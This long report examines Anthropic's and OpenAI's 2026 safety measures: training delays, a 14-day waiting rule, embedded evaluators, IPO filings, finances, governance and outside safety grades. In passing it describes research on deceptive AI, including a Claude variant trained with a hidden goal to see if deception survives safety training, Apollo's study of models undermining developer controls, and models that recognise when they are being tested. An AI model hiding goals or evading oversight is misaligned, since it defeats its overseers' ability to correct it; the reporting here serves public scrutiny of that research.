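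Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Freedom Bunker reports that the company had stopped releasing new frontier models generally until it got better at detecting misuse.

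Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and every improvement depended on the new round of pretraining, the delay would have halved that lead. But a lab can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning, as Kourabi and Patel believe OpenAI did for 18 months. The chips also didn't have to sit idle, since Anthropic had told investors that demand exceeded its capacity. Six weeks is therefore closer to the most time Anthropic could have lost than to a likely estimate.

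The hold on releases might eventually cost Anthropic more, because it earns most of its revenue from recent models. But at the end of November, the company had two three-week-old models to sell, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. The writer still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because its prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The disclosure would be hard to explain purely as publicity, since Anthropic first made it in a list of risks to investors.

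The objection also leaves out METR, whose staff now work inside Anthropic with wide access. They could probably check the training schedule, but they do not appear to have vouched for it.

### What a 14-day wait does

Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule in November. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend the wait.

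Suppose a new model makes research twice as fast as the old one did. During the wait, Anthropic's researchers still have the old model, so in 14 days they do work that would have taken 7 days with the new one. The rule has cost them 7 days. If the new model makes research s times as fast, the loss in days is:

14 × (1 − 1/s)

That comes to 2.8 days for a model that is 25 percent faster and 12.6 days for one that is ten times as fast. The rule therefore causes a longer delay as self-improvement becomes more powerful, but never more than 14 days per model. It may cause no delay if Anthropic would have spent those two weeks testing the model anyway.

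The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days, the length Anthropic adopted, would add at most 84 days, or 42 if each model doubles the speed of research. Six waits of 90 days, the longest Amodei wants from Congress, would add at most 540 days, or 270 on the same assumption. Only the 90-day waits, then, might provide something like the extra year he asked for in September.

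Amodei presents the 14 days as a small first step, and Anthropic may lengthen them. They also give people some time to study a model before it helps build its successor. But Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and safety work is hard to separate from other research, as OpenAI's work on CriticGPT showed.

He also wants the law to stop companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, according to WPXI. This resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind everyone. He would let states pass stricter rules than Congress, and complying with the new law would not by itself protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions, which are hard to explain as attempts to get lighter regulation.

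Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, warns of regulatory capture. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that large labs with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out, and that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who would enforce them. The second point deserves an answer, because an agency that could extend a rival's wait would have great power. Whether the rules would shut others out depends on their wording. If Congress copied Anthropic's rule, the wait would handicap the leaders, because it would apply only to models that advance the frontier, and a lab that was catching up could use its newest model immediately.

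### Are the evaluators in place?

Evaluators had started work at Anthropic by December, and OpenAI had signed agreements for short pilots. Neither arrangement fully matches what the chief executives promised in September.

Embedded evaluators would be outsiders who watch a lab from within, as bank supervisors sometimes do at banks. They could see how the lab trains models, talk to staff and check whether it follows its own safety rules. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to control what they publish, have no other significant business with the lab and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

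Anthropic's first choice fits those conditions poorly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group, and said it would fund the work directly. METR fits them better, since it is a nonprofit that specialises in evaluating frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator.

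After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated in early findings in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI, WPXI reported. This supports Amodei's claim that progress had sped up. It also means that Anthropic, which was asking everyone to slow down, had itself been accelerating. The estimate can't show whether Anthropic slowed after September, but repeating it could.

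The hardest negotiations concerned publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cited two unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October both labs were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

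A lab has secrets to protect, since an evaluator who moves to a rival could take valuable methods along. But readers may need the same details to judge a risk. If a report says that a training method encourages deception and the lab removes the description of the method, readers can't assess the claim.

The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November appear narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Under "scoped rules of access", six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

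The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work. He welcomes the pilots and considers the partners credible, but concludes that the pilots do not fulfil Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI linked the pilots to the White House accord, whose terms were less demanding than that promise.

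One of Apollo's terms restricts what it can publish from employees' accounts. If an engineer told the assessors that a manager had ordered the team to ignore a warning, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, perhaps from internal records. If neither happened, Apollo could not report what the engineer said, but it could say that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

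Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't determine who is right. Evaluators who rely on interviews will still find their work harder if staff believe the account.

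The table sets these actions beside the other restraint of 2026. The costs are rough judgements, because neither company has published figures.

| Action | Duration | Likely cost | Voluntary or forced | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Voluntary, by its own account | None of the estimated cost |
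| OpenAI's first training pause | Announced 18 August, over by 20 September | Some delay to new models | Followed an incident | None reported |
| OpenAI's second training pause | 11 days | Up to 11 days of progress | Followed an incident | METR and Redwood had not verified earlier fixes |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks, still in force | At most six weeks of progress | Voluntary, by its own account | None reported |
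| Anthropic pauses general releases | Open-ended | Sales of new models | Voluntary, to reduce misuse | Customers can see what is on sale |
| Anthropic's waiting rule | 14 days per frontier model | A few days of research per model | Voluntary | None reported |
| Anthropic admits METR | Began by 15 October | Staff time, and possible leaks or embarrassment | Voluntary | METR can report on its own access |
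| OpenAI's pilots | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Similar, with tighter limits on access | Promised voluntarily, under political pressure | Apollo can report on its own limits |

The long delay to Mythos is the best evidence here that Anthropic will give something up for safety. It came before the appeals and, if Amodei's estimate is right, cost more than anything the company has announced since. But Mowshowitz cautions that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic into the right decision in ways that are not obvious. A company short of computing power could have had practical reasons to postpone a model that needs a lot of it.

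### Investors and insiders

AI stocks fell after the September appeals. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45, according to WPXI. They had dipped below the $83 offering price the week before. Someone who agrees with Gary Marcus that the talk of a slowdown was "pre-IPO marketing" might cite the rise as evidence that warnings sell shares.

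The rise doesn't show that. As Tech Trenches points out, MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The training delay had also been disclosed in the prospectus five weeks earlier. Investors may have liked the essay, or decided that a six-week delay would not hurt the business much.

Marketing is a less convincing explanation for the conduct of people who work at these companies. Evan Hubinger stated his fear of extinction publicly while employed at Anthropic, and Coxon gave up unvested equity when he left. Amodei's first essay followed the departure of researchers who had voiced such concerns. But an executive can respond to frightened staff because he shares their fear or because he needs to keep them, and the September plan would have served both purposes.

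## Anthropic's coding business and what it told investors

Anthropic had held back a model before its delays of 2026. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of selling it. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally kept its capabilities research private because it did not want to speed up progress in the field. It had started offering Claude to customers only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Even then, Anthropic approved each user of the first Claude, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. The general public got access in July 2023, with Claude 2.

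In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic pitch deck. The company wanted to raise up to $5 billion and build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It told investors that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

The two documents are only just compatible. In *Core Views*, Anthropic said it was discreet about its research and cautious about releases, and it did not promise to stay behind its rivals. But Anthropic expected that no one would be able to catch the leaders of 2025, so it had to be one of them, and a model good enough for that would push its rivals to go faster.

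### How coding came to pay for the race

By the end of May 2025, Anthropic's run rate had reached $3 billion. Most of it came from selling models to other companies, and code generation was a key factor, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*. Amodei said in an interview for Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* that many of these customers built Claude into their own products.

Anthropic then put more effort into a product of its own, Claude Code, an agent that writes and changes software on a programmer's instructions. Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its launch in mid-2025 and later passed $2.5 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The whole company's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion by late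 May.

Claude Code's $2.5 billion was less than a fifth of the total even in February. That figure understates how much Anthropic depends on coding, because programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's share of the business coding market at 54 percent, and warns that its revenue base would narrow if that market levelled off before Anthropic found others.

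Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed. In *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026), the former dotcom analyst Henry Blodget calculates that monthly growth fell from 88 percent in February to 4 percent in September. The February figure looks high compared with growth in the run rates Anthropic announced, which was 36 percent from February to March and 58 percent from March to April. But the quarterly figures also show a sharp slowdown, from 145 percent growth in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

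By 2026, customers were paying Anthropic to speed up AI capabilities, which it had not wanted to do in 2023. A better coding model is also a better tool for AI research, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's own code, so the company's main business is largely the same work as its route to recursive self-improvement.

### Why Anthropic wants to be at the frontier

Anthropic's original reason for building advanced models was that safety research needs them. When Vox visited in 2023, Evan Hubinger was planning to train a version of Claude with a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a hidden one, using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply standard safety training and see whether the hidden goal survived. Jared Kaplan warned him not to assume it would survive. Hubinger replied that if the deception disappeared, they might not have tried hard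 enough to create it.

An experiment like this needs a model that can keep up a deception, but the lab doesn't have to sell that model. Anthropic had used the first Claude for research without selling it. The argument therefore justifies training powerful models better than it justifies releasing them, although somebody has to pay for the training.

In his November essay, Amodei put more weight on Anthropic's influence over other companies, which comes partly from their losing recruits to it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best when Anthropic leads, even though leading also speeds up the field. He also thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

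Mowshowitz objects that a company which races to superintelligence to lead on safety encourages its rivals to race too, as well as to copy its safety practices. If those practices are still inadequate, he thinks the world ends up worse off. He also suspects that some applicants praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it. Whether the strategy is worthwhile depends on how much it spreads safety compared with how much sooner it brings superintelligence, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

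### How far to trust a prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It filed an amendment on 2 November, adding its third-quarter results.

These documents are better evidence than a blog post because American law lets investors sue a company if its prospectus contains an important falsehood or omits something they needed to know. Investors generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

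But the law also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, because a company that warned of a problem is harder to sue if it occurs. A risk factor therefore shows that Anthropic considers a problem possible, but reveals little about how likely Anthropic thinks the problem is. Statements of fact, such as a revenue figure or a delay that has already begun, are more informative.

Anthropic devoted more of its draft IPO prospectus to risk factors than SpaceX, which owns xAI, did in its own. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found that risk factors filled about 80 of 261 pages (31 percent) in Anthropic's draft and 38 of 277 (14 percent) in SpaceX's.

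Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, found that Anthropic's IPO filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down the company's willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers how AI's harms could hurt the company but not how they could hurt everyone else. A prospectus is meant to cover risks to the company, but he would like Anthropic to publish a second document about risks to the public.

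Chakravorti also highlights a warning that Anthropic's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If someone harmed by Claude used those statements to show a court that the company had foreseen the danger, they could cost Anthropic money.

### What Anthropic told investors about speed and safety

In the draft that Wang and Soni saw, Anthropic wrote that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". This fits the disclosure that more than 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.

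Customers can also leave quickly. Five customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers have no long-term contract, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). PitchBook thinks that Claude Code is so deeply embedded in customers' testing and compliance systems that a better rival model would not dislodge it. That may keep customers from leaving, but growth still slowed in the third quarter.

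Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without "similar constraints", Yeni Şafak reported. It also called safety work "resource-intensive" and said the return on it was unclear. These admissions could put off some share buyers, so they are more credible than a general statement that safety matters.

The draft contained no figure for safety spending. Earlier in September, Anthropic had said that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Tom's Hardware estimated that serving customers used at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of the year. If that is right and research used the rest, safety's share of the total was between about 4 and 6 percent. One week may not be typical, and the result depends on which projects Anthropic counted as safety.

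Anthropic's plan for growth depends on AI that improves AI. According to thezvi, the company calls this "closing the loop" and treats it as the core of its business. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company added in the November amendment that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy and probably refers to the point at which AI compresses two years of progress into one. If so, Anthropic was telling investors that its remaining promises to delay might soon apply, though they would still depend on what its competitors did.

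Anthropic also warned that models building their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Its models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic wanted investors' money for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admitted that safety might not keep up.

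In the filing, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident. Victims would then have to rely on Anthropic's assets, which might not be enough. Liability would therefore be a weaker deterrent for the worst accidents. In 2024, Anthropic had asked California to rely more on liability and less on enforcement before harm occurs.

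Political backlash could hurt the company well before any catastrophe. Chakravorti lists job losses and the concentration of power in the industry among the harms that Anthropic presented as risks to itself, and both could turn voters against the company. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) pointed to growing populist discontent with AI and an unresolved dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

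As thezvi reads Anthropic's filing, the company told investors that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. According to Tech Trenches, the pretraining delay disclosed in the same filing was a limited exception, meant to protect the model weights from theft.

Anthropic had already had to explain why it released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic argued in its launch announcement that the call for a slower pace was mainly about future models that could fully automate AI research. That distinction is fair, since a model can speed up research without automating all of it. But it will justify fewer releases as models improve, and six weeks later Anthropic told investors that dramatic acceleration might be imminent.

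### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that was a non-cash charge for a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

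Published totals for Anthropic's future commitments range from $320.0 billion to $895.4 billion because they count different things. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* gives both figures as the company's own, the lower from a table of contractual obligations and the higher as an aggregate. The aggregate includes contracts signed after 30 September, and the table probably also leaves out leases that had not yet begun.

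Reuters counted at least $518 billion in the October filing, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*. About 80 percent of that, or $414 billion, is money that Anthropic either can't cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. This is close to the $417 billion that Yeni Şafak gives for binding payments. The higher totals also include contracts that Anthropic could leave, such as the one with SpaceXAI, and others whose cost depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver.

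| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $320.0 billion | Obligations in the amendment's table, nearly all of them purchases | The National Law Review |
| $417 billion | Payments due regardless of business conditions | Yeni Şafak |
| $518 billion | Minimum commitments over ten years, about 80 percent of them binding | 24 Chasa |
| $807 billion | The most that contracts in the October filing could cost, including ones Anthropic can cancel | Muppidi and Hirsch |
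| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases, including contracts signed after September | Rijo |

Anthropic's total does not include another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments, whose amount is not fixed. In the week between the two filings, its commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

### Could Anthropic afford to pause?

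Anthropic has $69.8 billion of commitments due in the twelve months to September 2027. Four quarters like the third would bring in $67.8 billion. The company also has to pay staff and other operating costs, which were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding compute and the non-cash donation charge. At that rate they would add $22.7 billion over a year, bringing its total payments to roughly $92.5 billion.

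The table compares this sum with three levels of revenue. The first starts from the third quarter's monthly average and assumes that growth continues at September's rate of 4 percent a month. The third is a guess at what revenue might be if Anthropic stopped releasing models while its rivals continued to.

| Revenue over the year | Amount | Payments | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4 percent a month | $88.3 billion | $92.5 billion | $4.2 billion |
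| Stays at the third-quarter level | $67.8 billion | $92.5 billion | $24.7 billion |
| Falls to half that level | $33.9 billion | $92.5 billion | $58.6 billion |

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then raised about $79.4 billion in its public offering and $26 billion in a private sale of shares, bringing the total to about $237 billion. That is about four times the largest shortfall in the table. The estimate is rough, because some of the other costs are paid in shares and Anthropic may rent more compute than it has committed to. But it is hard to see how a pause of several months would bankrupt the company.

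The contracts become a heavier burden later. CNN Chile reports that $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030. Payments after the first year average about $116 billion a year, or 1.7 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue stopped growing and Anthropic had to pay every contract in full, it would run out of cash during 2030.

So the debts are a poor excuse for refusing a short pause, though they help explain why Anthropic wants any long slowdown to apply to its rivals too. If every lab slowed down, Anthropic would be less likely to lose customers to a newer model and could use its fixed supply of chips to serve its customers.

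Delaying a training run may even improve Anthropic's results for a quarter. In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, the company described training and serving Claude on all four major families of chips. According to CNN Chile, it manages these chips as a single pool, so it could move many of them from a postponed training run to serving paying customers, or rent less of the expensive short-term compute. The delay would hurt results later if rivals had better models to sell by the time Anthropic finished its own.

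### Who can say no

Anthropic's public shareholders can't force the company to move faster by voting, because the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The share gives the founders no right to profits, though they also own ordinary shares.

The founders cannot vote on most board seats, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

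If the company's safety staff wanted to stop a training run and Amodei refused, the four directors whom the trust elects could outvote the other three and order him to stop. If those four sided with him, the trust could replace them. But thezvi reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust could therefore resist the founders only if enough employees took its side.

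The employees vote through special shares, and how many each person gets depends almost entirely on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. The people with the most votes have therefore promised to give away some of their wealth, but a higher share price still means more money for the causes they support. To thezvi, the trust itself looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

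As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce this duty, but members of the public can't. The company must also report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti says its reports so far describe effort more than results.

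This duty does more to permit caution than to require it. Directors could cite the company's purpose if shareholders sued over a delayed model, but they could also defend a rushed one by saying they had weighed the same interests and decided that staying at the frontier served humanity. The founders and the trust together have enough power to slow the company down, so they can't blame shareholders' votes for racing.

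### The listing and Amodei's pledge

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Strong demand let it price its shares at $83, above the original range of $70 to $78, and sell about 980 million instead of 825 million, according to The Tech Portal. The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All make chips or run data centres, so they have a reason beyond the share price to want Anthropic to keep expanding.

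Amodei promised that day to take as long as necessary over safety. He also wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", and claimed that the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", Hindustan Times reported.

The company's cash supports this claim. Anthropic had raised money from private investors in February and again in May, and a company that needs money that often has to keep investors enthusiastic. With about $237 billion in cash, Anthropic could lose a year's growth without raising more. Its shareholders also can't remove the founders.

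But shareholders can sell, and a company's shares may fall sharply if it misses the forecast behind its valuation. The valuation of more than $2 trillion that Anthropic's owners had hoped for rested on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028, according to Dagens PS. That is nearly three times the third-quarter rate. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, while most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year. During that year, people who decide to delay a model could reduce their own wealth just before they are free to sell.

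Amodei's promise about political pressure is harder to judge. In October, Politico revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. After critics objected, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part. The law Amodei proposed in his essay after the listing was stricter and left states free to go further. That slightly supports his claim, but a draft meant for legislators may be a better guide than an essay to what Anthropic would settle for.

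Before it listed, Anthropic had disclosed a training delay of more than a month, so the six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November can't show whether the listing changed anything. If he extends the delay in January after a weak quarter or a rival's successful launch, that will be good evidence that the listing has not weakened his resolve. If training starts on time, that won't show whether his resolve has weakened, unless METR or another evaluator reports that the security work was unfinished.

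Staffing and computing power could also provide evidence. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security and that more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so the two groups together are probably around 3 percent of its staff. If the company published these staffing numbers every quarter, along with safety's share of research compute, outsiders could see whether the figures fell when growth slowed.

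Anthropic's next compute contracts will be harder to present favorably. Anthropic told investors that short-term compute costs significantly more than compute under multi-year commitments, so a company has to pay extra for the freedom to cut back. One that seriously expected to pause would pay extra for part of its supply, or negotiate the right to postpone deliveries.

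## How outsiders grade the labs

Few people have time to compare a lab's safety policy with its prospectus and its lobbying, so several groups do some of this work and publish scores. The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition appeared in July. Competition may reward labs for putting profit before safety, and the institute hopes public comparisons will counter this by affecting labs' reputations. In the two-lab game, this would work if a bad grade took away more than the one point a lab gains by racing.

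### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute's staff gathered mostly public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent out a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese lab Z.ai answered. xAI had answered the previous survey but did not answer this one.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

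Some indicators concern a company's conduct, such as how it responded to serious incidents or treated whistleblowers. Others concern what it has published or signed, such as whether it discloses the standing instructions it gives its models and whether it filled in the institute's survey.

| Company | Score | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
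| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and would probably have got one if a single reviewer had graded it one full letter higher in one domain.

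The three leading labs all did best in information sharing and worst in existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The reviewers found that no company had run controlled trials of how much its current flagship model could help people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use" by its staff.

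A reviewer accused companies of "safety-washing", or promoting their products as safer than rivals' when they differed only marginally on the largest risks. This criticism supports the explanation that labs talk about safety as marketing.

### The finding on pauses, and the replies

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened their promises to pause, and that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its promise. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

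In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, Russell wrote that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, which still require the company to justify going ahead, although each company judges its own justification.

Anthropic's overall score hardly changed, from 2.64 in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* to 2.66 a year later, by which time Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the institute changed some indicators and added a reviewer in between. Each domain also counts for only a sixth of the total. If the reviewers had marked Anthropic down by a whole letter for its safety framework, its overall score would have fallen by only 0.17, and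 improvements in other domains could have offset that.

Axios published no response to this finding from the four labs, though Anthropic had defended its new policy when announcing it. Mistral, the French company in last place, argued in reply that the index penalises developers of open models, because the businesses that use such models can choose their own safety controls. It also thought it was risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

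Mistral's objection is reasonable for some indicators. One is whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which is hardly possible once anyone can download the weights. But publishing weights doesn't stop a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Mistral had published neither, though it had promised a framework at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

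Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an interest in believing this, and the public evidence is mixed. More than half the companies took part, but xAI stopped answering and Anthropic has not restored its promise.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

The institute's reviewers judge how safe a company's practices are. A narrower approach is to check whether a company kept each of its promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including promises to test their models for dangers and protect the models' weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

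Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. If they found no adequate evidence that a company had kept a promise, they gave it zero for that promise.

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3 percent. Anthropic had 24 and Google 23. Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, came last with 4. The average score was about 53 percent.

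The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. The difference appears to come from the data-analysis company Palantir, which gets no points in the paper's text but full marks in its table. The companies did next worst on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, averaging 34.4 percent.

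A low security score doesn't necessarily mean that a company's security was bad. A company may reasonably keep quiet about how it guards its weights, since a description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company had documented each of the three security measures they looked for.

High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92.2 percent for making AI-generated audio and images identifiable, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

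OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research, although it had disbanded its Superalignment team by the end of 2024. The researchers did not use press reports or leaks, and the White House commitment set no minimum amount of research. A company could therefore earn the point by publishing papers, even if it refused its safety team's requests for chips. But both OpenAI and Anthropic failed on empowering their trust and safety teams.

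### Rating the safety frameworks

Other graders concentrate on the safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed seven criteria, 21 indicators and a six-grade scale. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, built its own rating system. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, no company scored above 4 out of 5, SaferAI's threshold for strong risk management.

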